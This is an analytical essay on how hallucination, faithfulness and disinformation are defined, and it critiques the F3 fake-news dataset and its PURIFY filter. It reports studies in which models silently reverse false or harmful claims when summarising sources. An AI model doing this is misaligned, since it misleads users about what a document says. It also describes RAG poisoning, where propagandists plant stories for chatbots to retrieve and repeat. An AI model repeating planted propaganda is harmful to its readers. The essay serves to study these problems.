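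The formula cannot enforce the exclusion because it uses only the claims in the output. The paper is also not entirely consistent about the exclusion. Elsewhere it allows that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements when it has only partial information. Under the exclusion, if the model gave the wrong birthdays because its training had rewarded guessing, its answers were errors of incentive and not hallucinations in the narrow sense, yet most researchers would call them textbook hallucinations.

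The formula is more practical for someone who has only the text, because the narrow sense requires evidence about what the model represented as true. But a "hallucination" identified by the formula was not necessarily accidental.

The label "unknown" causes a different disagreement. Liu and colleagues imagine a user asking for the capital of Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film. The model retrieves a document saying that Freedonia is fictional and has no capital, but replies that the capital is Freedstadt and the population is two million. The claim about the capital is false, while the one about the population is unknown because nothing settles how many people live there. If the model had given only the population, its answer would not have been a hallucination under the formula.

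Maynez and colleagues would have counted it, because their rule covers anything the document does not support, including true additions. Similar rules were still in use in 2026. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs a model to check summaries one sentence at a time and to fail any sentence that adds information not in the source, or whenever it is in doubt. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, annotators counted an unsupported claim about the real world as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, but treated a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty as an ordinary error.

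One could bring the formula closer to the stricter rule by assuming that anything the document omits is false in the reference world. The TechCorp example may already include this assumption, since it treats the article as a "complete and authoritative description of the events". But the correct vote count that the summarising program added to the Harrow Bay story would then be "false" too. Whether a true addition is a hallucination therefore depends on whether omitted claims are false or undecided in the reference world.

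### The eight combinations

The questions about truth, source and intent have eight possible combinations of answers, and the rewrites of the library story covered six. The table covers all eight, using this invented item as the source: "The Harrow Bay clinic gave 800 flu vaccinations in October. Two of the patients fainted." Both sentences are true except where noted in the table.

| True? | Follows the item? | Meant to mislead? | Example | Status |
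|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A program writes that the clinic gave 800 flu vaccinations. | An accurate summary |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A campaigner writes only that two patients fainted after flu vaccinations, to make the vaccine look dangerous. | A faithful fake. Whether it is disinformation is contested. |
| Yes | No | No | A program adds that both patients recovered within minutes, which is right. | An unfaithful truth. Whether it is a hallucination is contested. |
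| Yes | No | Yes | A campaigner adds that one of the two has since died. She has, but in a car crash. | Both labels are contested. |
| No | Yes | No | The clinic miscounted and gave only 80 vaccinations. A program repeats the figure of 800. | A faithful fake that nobody intended. Impossible if the item is true. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The clinic's manager invented the figure to win funding, and has a program summarise the item. | A faithful fake and disinformation. Impossible if the item is true. |
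| No | No | No | A program writes that two patients died. | An ordinary hallucination |
| No | No | Yes | A campaigner has a program write that two patients died. | Disinformation, and a hallucination under the formula |

The two combinations in which a false text follows its source have no examples as long as the source is true. Examples quickly become common once programs start drawing on the open web, where sources can be false.

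Whether true texts meant to mislead count as disinformation is disputed, because Floridi's 2011 definition requires falsehood and Fallis's does not. A liar who departs from the source but happens to write something true belongs in the same row as the campaigner who mentions the death, though the liar's text may not mislead anyone.

A true text can be unfaithful by adding to its source or, if the source is false, by contradicting it. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary stating that water is odourless is correct, but it is a hallucination by the paper's definition because it contradicts the passage.

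### Jokes repeated as facts

Google's answer about microscopic bees is false but follows its source. The journalist who runs Alex Reviews Tech got the answer by searching from Australia for "bees in my computer", and traced it to an April Fool's post from 2021. He points out that hardly anyone would search for this. Google offered a similar defence in 2024, when users complained that its AI Overviews were presenting satire as fact and a spokesperson called the circulating examples "generally very uncommon queries" (Fortune, 2024).

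A second case from 2025 began with an April Fool's joke. According to TechSpot, the Welsh journalist Ben Black invented a story in 2020 about the town of Cwmbran setting a world record for roundabouts. The next day he updated the article to explain that it was a joke, but a larger publication ran the story as news anyway and refused to take it down. Five years later, Google's AI Overview summarized the story and presented it as fact.

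The summaries may match the jokes sentence by sentence, but they change something important when they assert an April Fool's story that its publisher did not assert. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about certainty when they insist that a checker should not treat "X is likely true" as the claim "X is true". If a checker should preserve a hedge, it seems reasonable to preserve the fact that something is a joke.

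On that view, the bees answer was unfaithful after all. The argument is stronger for the roundabouts because it doesn't depend on tone. Black's updated page stated explicitly that the story was a joke, so a summary that leaves out the correction does not follow the page. But if the program took the story from the publication that had run it as news, it may have followed its source exactly.

Nobody in either case seems to have wanted to give readers a lasting false belief. The fault lies with whoever chose the source without recognising what it was. People make this mistake too, as the other publication did. But the summary's faithfulness makes no difference to someone using a search engine, because they asked about computers or roundabouts, not about a particular web page.

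### Planted propaganda

Propagandists can exploit the same weakness. Many chatbots now search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Propagandists with no access to the model can get a chatbot to repeat false stories by publishing them where it is likely to find them. Demos, a British think tank, calls this "RAG poisoning" when the stories are on sites that look trustworthy.

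In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was flooding the web with pro-Kremlin stories so that language models would pick them up. In NewsGuard's audit, ten leading AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, repeated the network's false stories 33% of the time, according to *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence* (2026), a Czech account on the Blog & Podcast by Pepik Hipik & Knižní kočka.

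InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises a Demos study of 3,000 answers from five models. The study looked at claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the European Union has sanctioned. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and only 52% openly refuted them. In one case a Mistral model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in a large cryptocurrency-mining operation at state power stations, and cited the organisation as its source.

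The Global Disinformation Index reported the highest rates in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked chatbots about "data voids", topics that mainstream news outlets had barely covered and on which a chatbot may find little except propaganda. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

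Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, think earlier work exaggerated how much chatbots spread Kremlin propaganda. They built an automated system for auditing chatbots and found that leading models were much less likely to repeat or cite this propaganda than previous audits had suggested. This held for questions about stories the Kremlin was promoting, and even more for general questions about Ukraine. When the models did present the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier audits for using so few questions and for relying on manual assessment, which is too slow to cover many questions.

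These findings conflict less than they seem to. Greene and Shapiro's results are a better guide to how often ordinary users see propaganda than GDI's 70%, because GDI deliberately chose topics on which it expected chatbots to do badly. But the average can be low even if the rate is high on obscure topics, which propagandists can most easily dominate. The audits also count different things. Supporting a false claim is worse than using it without naming its origin, and both are worse than repeating it to question it.

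Naming the source of a claim can change whether an answer is true. The statement "Ukrainian officials are mining cryptocurrency" is false, but it becomes true when attributed, as in "The Foundation to Battle Injustice accuses Ukrainian officials of mining cryptocurrency". Both versions can come from an accurate reading of the same page. GDI therefore accepts that a chatbot may cite a hostile site if it clearly identifies the site and adds context, debunking the claims where necessary.

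The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports a finding by Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, that most chatbots give users access to content from Russian state media that the EU has sanctioned. A chatbot might undermine those sanctions by quoting the state broadcaster RT accurately and by name, without asserting anything false. This finding should therefore not be counted with the others as evidence that chatbots spread falsehoods.

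Planted stories also show why it matters whose intent we consider. The developer does not want its chatbot to repeat them, and an accurate summary is no evidence that the model represents them as false. But the people who planted the stories do want to mislead, and they are using the chatbot to do it. On Fallis's account, the stories have the function of misleading because someone designed them to mislead, and it is hard to see why they would lose that function when a program copies them. Rambod and colleagues classify chatbot output as mere pollution only if no human campaign is behind it, and here there is one. The chatbot's answer can therefore be disinformation even though the model summarized the stories accurately and its developer meant no harm.

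Checking answers against their sources will not solve this problem, since an accurate copy of a misleading source passes the test. Training a model to stick more closely to whatever it retrieves could even make the problem worse. The remedy has to come earlier, in the choice of sources. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites to exclude, though this would inconvenience a journalist who wants to know what claims those sites are publishing.

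### True statements that mislead

A text can mislead even when it is faithful to a true source. The campaigner who mentions only the two patients who fainted has used a true sentence from a true item. A program could do something similar by accident. It might summarize the TechCorp article as "TechCorp reported quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion", which is accurate, but an investor would also want to know that analysts had expected more and that the shares had fallen 8%.

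The formal definition doesn't work well for such texts because it applies to one claim at a time. A text made up entirely of true claims cannot contain a hallucination, however misleading it is as a whole. A checker could try to include what the text implies. Many readers would infer from the campaigner's sentence that fainting is common after a flu vaccination, and the checker could add that inference to the list of claims and mark it false. Liu and colleagues leave some room for this, since they sometimes write of claims that an output implies. But readers draw different inferences, and a checker who counts too many of them could find a hallucination in almost any text.

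Tests that check a summary one sentence at a time, as in *Averaging Bias*, have the same limitation. They can show that a sentence is supported but not that another sentence is missing. Penalising every omission would not help, because a summary is meant to leave things out. A checker would first have to decide which facts a reader needs, and that depends on the reader. For the same reason, an omission on its own is weak evidence of intent. The campaigner's sentence about fainting could equally have come from a careless program, or from a nurse reporting to a colleague who already knew how many people had been vaccinated.

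However, checkers can detect some kinds of slanted framing. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) sort summaries by whether and how they change the strength of a source's claims. A summary is unfaithful if it uses "alleges" for something the source describes as confirmed, even though the basic claim remains. It is also unfaithful if it adds a word such as "debunked" that the source did not use. This method catches framing that alters the source, but not a writer who picks the most alarming true sentence and copies it exactly.

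### Summaries that add true facts

Unfaithful truths are common in summaries by journalists. Maynez and colleagues' annotators found unsupported content in 76.9% of the BBC summaries that journalists had written, compared with 73.1% for the best of the four programs. Each "summary" was really the article's introductory sentence, which often gave facts that the rest of the article did not repeat. The researchers assumed, without checking, that these sentences were true. If they were right, about three-quarters of the journalists' sentences were unfaithful truths.

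The journalists' sentences were also the programs' training examples for summarising. A program trained on them learns to include details from outside the article, but it lacks the reporter's knowledge, so it may add details of the right kind that are wrong.

The annotators checked the programs' unfaithful summaries against sources such as Wikipedia and found few that were entirely true. Unfaithful but true summaries made up 7.8% of all the summaries by the best program and between 2.6% and 5.4% of those by the other three.

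In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) got a much more favourable result from a newer program, BART, on articles from the same BBC collection. They separately checked each of the 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details in 800 summaries.

| Detail in the summary | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.69% |
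| Not in the article, but true | 441 | 15.54% |
| Not in the article, and false or impossible to confirm | 421 | 14.83% |
| Misrepresents something in the article | 55 | 1.94% |

About half of the added details were therefore true, whereas Maynez and colleagues had found that over 90% of such additions were erroneous. BART may have been better, but the two studies also counted differently. Maynez and colleagues judged each summary as a whole, so one false detail made it not factual, however many true details it added. For example, one program correctly added "2016" to a summary about the London mayoral election but also mentioned a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist, so the summary was not factual overall. Cao and colleagues would have counted the year as true and the name as false.

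Both groups think that true additions can be useful. One article in the BBC collection referred only to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The addition would probably help readers who don't follow European politics. Maynez and colleagues find hallucinations acceptable "if they lead to better summaries that are factual", with factuality judged against both the document and background knowledge.

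To keep the useful additions, a developer needs a way to tell them from the false ones. Cao and colleagues estimated the probability of each detail twice, first with a language model given only the rest of the summary, then with a model also given the article. A detail was more likely to be an error if the article did little to raise its probability. A classifier using both probabilities, along with whether the detail appeared in the article, was 91% accurate at identifying whether details were factual, compared with 81% for checking only whether the words appeared in the article. When the researchers used the classifier to penalise false details while training a summariser, its summaries became more factual without copying more from the articles.

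Later researchers built this tolerance into their labels. For *FaithBench*, Bao and colleagues had annotators label hallucinations in 660 summaries by ten models. A hallucination was "benign" if it was clearly unsupported but readers would accept or welcome it because it agreed with world knowledge, common sense or logic. Other clear hallucinations were "unwanted", and disputed cases were "questionable". In 21.31% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the worst fault was a benign hallucination. That model ranked fourth of the ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but joint seventh when all three labels did. A buyer comparing hallucination rates would therefore need to know whether they include true additions.

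These rates apply to difficult cases, not to summaries in general, because Bao and colleagues selected passages on which automatic detectors disagreed. The annotators found it hard to agree on which hallucinations were benign, even though most were experts in detecting hallucinations.

Whether a true addition is a fault depends on what the reader wants the summary for. It is rarely a fault for someone who wants to understand the news, but it is for a lawyer or historian who needs to know what a document contained, because they may attribute the addition to the document. Even casual readers have reason to be careful, since BART's additions were wrong or unconfirmed about as often as they were right, and nothing in the summary showed which ones were right. Additions can also go out of date. A program trained on text from 2016 might still call Juncker president of the European Commission, an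 office he left in 2019.

### Silent corrections

Models sometimes correct a false source without telling the reader. To measure this, Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except for a claim presented as the conclusion of a large study. One version contained a claim that models agree with, and the other contained an opposing claim. Many of the opposing claims were false, including health misinformation and mathematical errors. The researchers asked models to summarise both versions and compared how often the summaries were faithful. A summary could still count as faithful if it included a separate note disagreeing with the source.

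All 22 models tested were less faithful to claims that conflicted with their beliefs, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap tended to be larger for bigger and more capable models. It was close to zero on subjective questions, where models have no firm beliefs.

The researchers also counted refusals and visible objections as unfaithful, so the size of the gap does not show how many corrections were silent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on safety topics it refused to write 46.6% of the summaries and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9% at one stage of its training. Zahraei and colleagues distinguish such reversals from hallucination, which they take to mean adding content that is absent from the source. In the older terminology, though, a summary that contradicts its source contains an intrinsic hallucination,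 even if the summary is true.

The Tulu-3 figure comes from just after a stage in which developers show the model pairs of answers and train it towards the preferred one. Before that stage, the model silently reversed only 6.2% of the claims. The researchers suspect that the people or programs choosing between answers tend to reject a faithful summary of a harmful claim because it looks harmful. When they changed another model's training pairs so that the faithful summary was preferred, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

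Silent reversals may be less common in ordinary use. Zahraei and colleagues also gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, the models were unfaithful to between 37.2% and 45.7% of the posts, mostly by softening the claims. Only 2 of 4,592 responses silently reversed a claim. The invented documents asserted their claims more forcefully than the posts did, which may have made reversals more likely.

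Models seem to have little trouble following a source that is false but not harmful. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) tested how well models turn structured data into sentences when the data are false. On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness was only 0.049 points lower for counterfactual data than for factual data, although a second judging model put the difference at 0.177. This fits with Zahraei and colleagues' finding that the gap was much smaller for factual and mathematical claims than for safety topics. Models may be more inclined to avoid passing on a harmful statement than to correct a false one.

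A model should correct its source if someone asks whether they should drink bleach. Zahraei and colleagues object to silent changes only when the user has asked what a document contains. Suppose a health official has a model summarise a website to check whether it spreads false claims about vaccines. If the model silently replaces those claims with accurate ones, every sentence of the summary may be true, but the official will wrongly conclude that the website is reliable. This case seems to fit Shao's category of errors caused by well-intentioned guardrails, except that the falsehood is about the website, not vaccines.

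A model can avoid the problem by reporting the claim and adding, separately, that it is false. Telling models to be faithful doesn't reliably make them do this. Zahraei and colleagues tried an instruction that also forbade models to add any knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own. It helped most of the fifteen models tested but made five worse. Without the instruction, one of the five, Gemma-3 12B, had often reported false claims accurately and added a note of disagreement, which the instruction prohibited.

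## The F3 news dataset: labelling text as fake by its departure from the source

A dataset for training a fake-news detector usually gives each text one label, "real" or "fake". One label cannot separately record whether a text is true, whether it agrees with its source and whether it was meant to deceive, so the dataset's builders have to decide what the label means. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues (2023) based it on agreement with a source. They had a model rewrite genuine news, and they kept a rewrite as "fake" if they had asked for a false version and the result departed from the original. They called that departure hallucination, so their test for disinformation depended partly on a definition of hallucination.

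The F3 dataset is historical because the models involved are long out of date, but a 2026 successor by the same lead author still uses a version of its labelling rule.

### How GPT-3.5 wrote both kinds of news

Lucas and colleagues began with 12,723 human-written articles and social media posts that fact-checkers had judged real or fake. Most came from two existing collections, CoAID (about COVID-19) and FakeNewsNet (which the researchers describe as political). They gathered the rest from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes.

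They then had GPT-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, rewrite real news under six instructions. Three asked for an accurate paraphrase, and the other three asked the model to turn the story into plausible fake news through minor, major or critical changes. The researchers labelled the paraphrases "real" and the altered stories "fake".

One original post compared deaths from COVID-19 with deaths from overdoses and put one at twice the other. The accurate rewrites changed "twice as many" to "doubled" or "two-fold". The minor fake raised the figure to five times and added the phrase "a crime against humanity". The major fake swapped the two causes of death, and the critical fake replaced the figure with a vague "MORE" and added the phrase "complete disaster".

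Having one model write both classes was a good decision, because a detector cannot separate F3's machine-written texts into those classes just by recognising machine writing. *Lost in Speech* (2026) describes how this shortcut works on synthetic benchmarks in which a model writes all the hallucinated texts and people write all the faithful ones. A detector can then get every answer right without learning anything about truth.

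### The PURIFY filter

Some of the paraphrases that GPT-3.5 was told to keep accurate contained inventions, and some of the fakes it was told to write contained nothing false. If the researchers had labelled every text by its instruction alone, they would have trained detectors to call some accurate texts fake and some false ones real, and then counted some of the detectors' correct answers as errors. They note that earlier studies of machine-written disinformation had not rigorously checked for this problem. They therefore built a filter called PURIFY.

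The filter relies on the originals being true. If they are, faithful paraphrases are true and contradictions are false. The filter is less reliable for unsupported additions, which may be true or false.

The first stage tested entailment, meaning whether one text follows logically from another. Three models (GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM-2 and LLaMA-2) compared each rewrite with its original and voted. A "real" text had to pass by majority vote, and a "fake" text had to fail.

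The second stage uses AlignScore, a program that rates from 0 to 1 how well a source supports a text. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), AlignScore divides the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and the text into sentences. It compares each sentence with every chunk, keeps the sentence's highest score, and averages these scores over the text. PURIFY kept fakes that scored from 0 to 0.36 and real texts that scored from 0.61 to 1.

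Lucas and colleagues calculated the two cutoffs from the spread of the scores:

Fake cutoff = ½ × [*Q*₉₀ + (IQR + SD)]

Real cutoff = ½ × [*Q*₉₀ + (IQR − SD)]

*Q*₉₀ is the score that 90% of the texts in that class do not exceed. IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores, and SD is their standard deviation. The cutoffs therefore depend on how GPT-3.5's rewrites scored, not on human judgements of which texts were accurate. Oddly, if every text scored 0.1 higher, each cutoff would rise by only 0.05, because *Q*₉₀ would rise by 0.1 but the two measures of spread would stay the same.

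Averaging over sentences matters more. Suppose a sentence scores 1 if the source supports it and 0 if it doesn't. A ten-sentence article with one planted falsehood then scores 0.9, which is too high for the filter to keep it as fake. The filter keeps a fake article of that length only if the source supports at most three sentences. A "real" article needs at least seven supported sentences, so it could contain three invented ones and still pass this stage, though the entailment vote should catch it.

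Trivial changes could also greatly alter AlignScore's results. Wang and colleagues tested it with a source saying that the Blue Ridge Mountains reach about 2,000 feet. A sentence giving their typical elevation as "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but the same sentence with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. In a one-sentence post, a difference as small as that missing comma could determine the label. Yet misspelling the name of Napoleon's wife, Marie Louise, as "Mari Louze" barely lowered the score.

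The researchers also measured how close each rewrite was to its original in context and meaning. The ranges for real and fake texts overlapped heavily, which suggests that the fakes at least stayed on topic.

### What the filter removed

| Stage | "Real" | "Fake" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's rewrites | | | 43,272 |
| After the entailment vote removed 3,617 | 19,459 | 20,196 | 39,655 |
| After AlignScore removed 8,707 "real" and 3,281 "fake" | 10,752 | 16,915 | 27,667 |

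The middle row's figures for each label come from adding the texts that AlignScore removed back to the final counts.

PURIFY removed 15,605 texts, or 36% of the total. Lucas and colleagues report that 38% of GPT-3.5's output contained "hallucinated misalignments", but they reached that figure by adding two percentages with different bases. The vote removed 8% of the original 43,272 texts, and AlignScore removed 30% of the remaining 39,655.

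Both figures combine paraphrases that seemed to contain inventions with fakes that seemed too accurate, so neither is a hallucination rate in the usual sense. AlignScore also removed about 45% of the remaining "real" texts but only 16% of the "fake" ones. GPT-3.5 may have been bad at paraphrasing, but the filter may also have been too strict with paraphrases. One of the two examples in the paper's appendix suggests that the filter sometimes was too strict.

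### A "fake" whose claims were accurate

The first example began as a post about Blake Masters, a US Senate candidate. According to the post, Masters supported Senator Lindsey Graham's "15-week bill", a proposed national limit on abortion. If the bill failed, he would introduce a federal ban on third-trimester abortions, which he had previously backed.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a minor fake. Its rewrite repeated that Masters supported the bill and planned to introduce the other ban, and called this "a direct attack on women's reproductive rights" and "outrageous and unacceptable". A majority of the three voting models classified the rewrite as consistent with the original, so PURIFY removed it.

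This was correct, or nearly correct, by the filter's own standard. An awkwardly placed full stop in the printed rewrite makes Masters seem to plan the second ban whether or not the first bill passes. Lucas and colleagues read the sentence as conditional, which is probably the right reading. The model's other additions are opinions, which the original cannot confirm or refute.

However, accurate claims in loaded language are a common form of propaganda. If the framing misleads readers, the post is a faithful fake. PURIFY could identify a fake only by its departure from the source, so it removed such posts from the dataset without relabelling them as "real".

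It isn't even clear that GPT-3.5 failed to follow its instructions. Lucas and colleagues concede that the angry tone is "consistent with the instruction to generate 'subtle misleading news'". The fuller wording of their instruction for minor fakes asked for a post that was both false and misleading. GPT-3.5 added no false elements, though the post it wrote was arguably misleading.

### A "real" post with something missing

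The second example began as a post about the US railroad industry in the first three quarters of 2022. It said the industry made $21 billion in profits and spent $25 billion on stock buybacks and dividends, its chief executives earned up to $20 million a year, and its workers had no guaranteed sick leave. GPT-3.5's version opened with "ALERT!" and repeated everything except the $25 billion. It passed the entailment vote, but its AlignScore was 0.60, just below the cutoff of 0.61 for real news, so PURIFY removed it.

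Lucas and colleagues say that the rewrite contains "minor extrinsic (nonfactual) hallucinations" because it leaves out the buybacks and dividends. But an extrinsic hallucination is an unsupported addition, not an omission. The researchers even asked for a summary in some of their instructions for real news, and a summary has to omit something.

The omission probably doesn't explain the score either. In the procedure that Wang and colleagues describe, AlignScore checks each sentence of the new text against the source, so leaving out a fact doesn't lower the average. A more likely cause is something GPT-3.5 added, such as the claim that profits "soar", when the original does not mention a rise. The opening word may also have lowered the score. If the program treated "ALERT!" as a sentence and scored it near 0, the average would be about 0.6 even if the other two sentences were well supported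 and scored 0.9 each.

The researchers may also have run the comparison in reverse, checking the original against the rewrite. They describe their entailment test in that direction, writing that a real rewrite should entail its original. Any omission would then lower the score, including the omissions that every summary makes, which might help explain why AlignScore removed so many "real" texts.

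Lucas and colleagues say they asked GPT-3.5 for real news in this example, but the printed instruction is "create minor categories of fake news", the same as for the Masters post. This looks like a copying error, since they judge the post by the cutoff for real news. The outcome would have been the same under the cutoff for fakes, because 0.60 is well above that limit of 0.36. Any text that scores between the two cutoffs is too inaccurate to be "real" and too accurate to be "fake".

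### Do hallucinations "intend to mislead"?

Lucas and colleagues define disinformation as "intentionally fabricating false information to mislead". They define hallucination as output that is unfaithful to the model's input because it either contradicts the input or is factually incorrect. They then write that disinformation and hallucinated text "both intend to mislead by definition".

That is true of disinformation as they define it, but neither their definition of hallucination nor the one in the survey they take the term from mentions intention. That survey, by Ji and colleagues, describes text-writing systems as prone to "hallucinate unintended text", which is close to the opposite of what Lucas and colleagues claim.

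Perhaps they meant only that both kinds of text tend to mislead people, which is more plausible but still not true by definition. For example, BART's addition of Mr Juncker's full name and title did not mislead anyone.

They may also have been thinking only of the fakes in F3, all of which GPT-3.5 wrote when instructed to falsify the news. The instruction, rather than the departure from the source, is the evidence that these falsehoods were ordered. The researchers wanted to test detectors, not to mislead readers, so the published fakes are probably side-effect disinformation in Fallis's sense.

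The claim about intention may come from an ambiguity at the start of the paper, where Lucas and colleagues say that models can generate disinformation "via malicious use or hallucination". Under their definition, an accidental falsehood cannot be disinformation. The statement and the definition would be consistent if hallucinations were intended to mislead, but there is no other reason to think they are.

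No label in F3 depends on the claim, because PURIFY is not designed to measure intention. People who use the dataset may mistakenly think it is. "Fake" in F3 means that the researchers asked for a false version and that the result scored as departing from its source.

### Faithfulness to the source and to the instruction

A second problem with the word "hallucination" is that Lucas and colleagues count both the original article and the instruction as the model's input, so a text can be unfaithful to either.

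| Instruction | What GPT-3.5 writes | Departs from the source? | Departs from the instruction? | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase accurately | An accurate paraphrase | No | No | Keep as "real" |
| Paraphrase accurately | A paraphrase with inventions | Yes | Yes | Remove |
| Make it fake | A false version | Yes | No | Keep as "fake" |
| Make it fake | An accurate version | No | Yes | Remove |

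When the instruction asks for an accurate version of the article, following the instruction also means being faithful to the article. When it asks for a false version, GPT-3.5 can follow the instruction only by departing from the article, so anything it writes is unfaithful to one of them and is a hallucination in that sense.

Lucas and colleagues use "hallucination" in both senses for the same texts. In the main text, they describe PURIFY as finding fake news that is "hallucination-free" and therefore cannot be fake. In the appendix, they say that such texts are unfaithful to the input and "categorize them as hallucinations to be removed". A text that was requested as fake news but stays accurate is therefore called hallucination-free in the main text and a hallucination in the appendix. The filter can still apply its rule consistently, but a reader told that it removed "hallucinations"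 cannot tell whether the removed texts were true or false.

The formal definition by Liu and colleagues avoids this conflict if the article is the reference world. An instruction to write something false doesn't make it true, so the false version contains a hallucination and the accurate version does not.

Other researchers give the two faults separate names. Huang and colleagues distinguish inconsistency with the context from inconsistency with the instruction, and restrict the second to unintentional departures from "non-malicious user instructions". An accurate reply to a propagandist's order for fake news would therefore not count as a hallucination. It is less clear whether their definition covers F3, because the researchers gave a similar order for a benign purpose. *HalluScan* (2026) uses a broader category, "instruction hallucination", for any failure to meet a prompt's explicit requirements,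 even a wrong format or length. An accurate "fake" would belong in that category rather than under faithfulness hallucination.

Lucas and colleagues stretched the term "hallucination", as other researchers have. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds that researchers still have no agreed definition of it. F3 shows what can go wrong when a single filter depends on more than one sense of the word.

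### How well detectors did on F3

Lucas and colleagues used F3 and the human-written news to compare several kinds of detector. None of them saw the original article when judging a rewrite. Some were language models, including GPT-3.5 itself, that received only a prompt asking whether the text was real or fake. Others were smaller models, such as BERT, that the researchers had trained on examples from the dataset.

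The scores are macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of that class's texts a detector finds with how often its labels for that class are correct. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, and a perfect score is 1. The paper's abstract reports GPT-3.5's results as "accuracy at 68-72%", but those figures are average macro-F1 scores. The table gives the results for articles, split by whether the underlying news came before or after GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021.

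| Detector | Human-written, earlier | Machine-written, earlier | Human-written, later | Machine-written, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompt only | 0.66 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.72 | 0.68–0.71 |
| BERT and similar models, trained | 0.70 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.51 | 0.71–0.76 |

The trained models did almost perfectly on earlier machine-written articles and much worse on later ones. Averaged over articles and posts, their score fell from 0.93 to 0.80, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 0.72 to 0.68. The researchers emphasise that GPT-3.5 was steadier, but the trained models still scored higher after their decline.

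The results for later machine-written articles are fragile because only 23 "real" articles of this kind passed the filter. The researchers divided them among three levels of paraphrase, so each score is based on about eight articles.

Most detectors also did worse on minor changes than on major or critical ones. GPT-3.5's score on earlier posts rose from 0.60 for minor changes to 0.76 for critical ones. Subtle fakes are probably harder to detect than these scores suggest, because the researchers tested the detectors on filtered data. An otherwise accurate article with one false detail would usually have scored too high on AlignScore to be included in the test.

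In the study, GPT-3.5 wrote the texts, voted on which ones to keep, and then served as a detector. The vote may have favoured texts that GPT-3.5 could easily classify as real or fake, which would inflate its score as a detector. This is possible even though the other voters could outvote it and it could see the originals when voting but not when detecting.

### What a detector can learn from F3

F3's labels depend on how a text relates to its source, but a detector is given only the text. It therefore has to rely on other features that happen to correlate with the label. Some of these are useful, because a model may have learned enough about the world to identify a false claim, or may detect that a story is implausible.

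Topic is a less useful clue. Among the machine-written articles, the political ones based on FakeNewsNet include 5,703 "fake" and only 681 "real", while the COVID-19 ones based on CoAID are more evenly split, with 5,667 "fake" and 6,289 "real". A detector that labelled every political article fake and every COVID-19 article real would be right about 65% of the time, with a macro-F1 of about 0.65. Three older kinds of detector that the researchers tested averaged between 0.65 and 0.68 on the earlier machine-written articles. This doesn't prove that they relied on topic, but a detector could have matched their scores using topic alone, whether or not the articles were true.

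Tone is another possible shortcut, because the instructions for fakes encouraged sensational or controversial twists, while those for real news asked for careful paraphrases. The Masters post made accurate claims in an angry tone, so it could have helped to correct this, but PURIFY discarded it for being accurate.

Filtering also removed the texts most useful for telling disinformation from hallucination. When GPT-3.5 added a false detail to a paraphrase that was meant to be accurate, it hallucinated. PURIFY was designed to discard such texts, so almost every false machine-written text left in F3 is one the researchers requested. A detector trained on the dataset therefore cannot learn how requested falsehoods differ from accidental ones. The discarded paraphrases could have supplied accidental ones from the same model and news stories, though someone would first have had to separate the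 real inventions from harmless cases like the railroad post.

Lucas and colleagues reasonably left these texts out because they wanted clear examples of real and fake news, and labelling a false paraphrase "real" would have been a mistake. The resulting dataset is suitable for studying whether a text is false, but it may not be suitable for studying why.

### The same rule in BLUFF

*BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to dozens of languages with newer models. Its filter, mPURIFY, still requires fakes to disagree with their sources. A fake must score no more than 3 for factual consistency with the original article, and a real text at least 4. An accurate but loaded text like the Masters post would therefore probably fail this filter too.

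One important improvement is that a model logs its changes as it writes each fake, and the filter checks that those changes appear in the finished article. The filter also checks for the requested manipulation tactics, which the researchers chose from a list of 36. Users of the dataset can therefore see what a model was supposed to falsify and how, instead of inferring it from a low score.

The new filter kept 78,443 of 181,966 texts, or 43.1%. More than half of the texts were removed for defects such as incomplete or badly formatted output before the quality checks, which removed only about a tenth of the remainder. The 43.1% figure therefore does not mean that the models failed to follow instructions more often than GPT-3.5 had.

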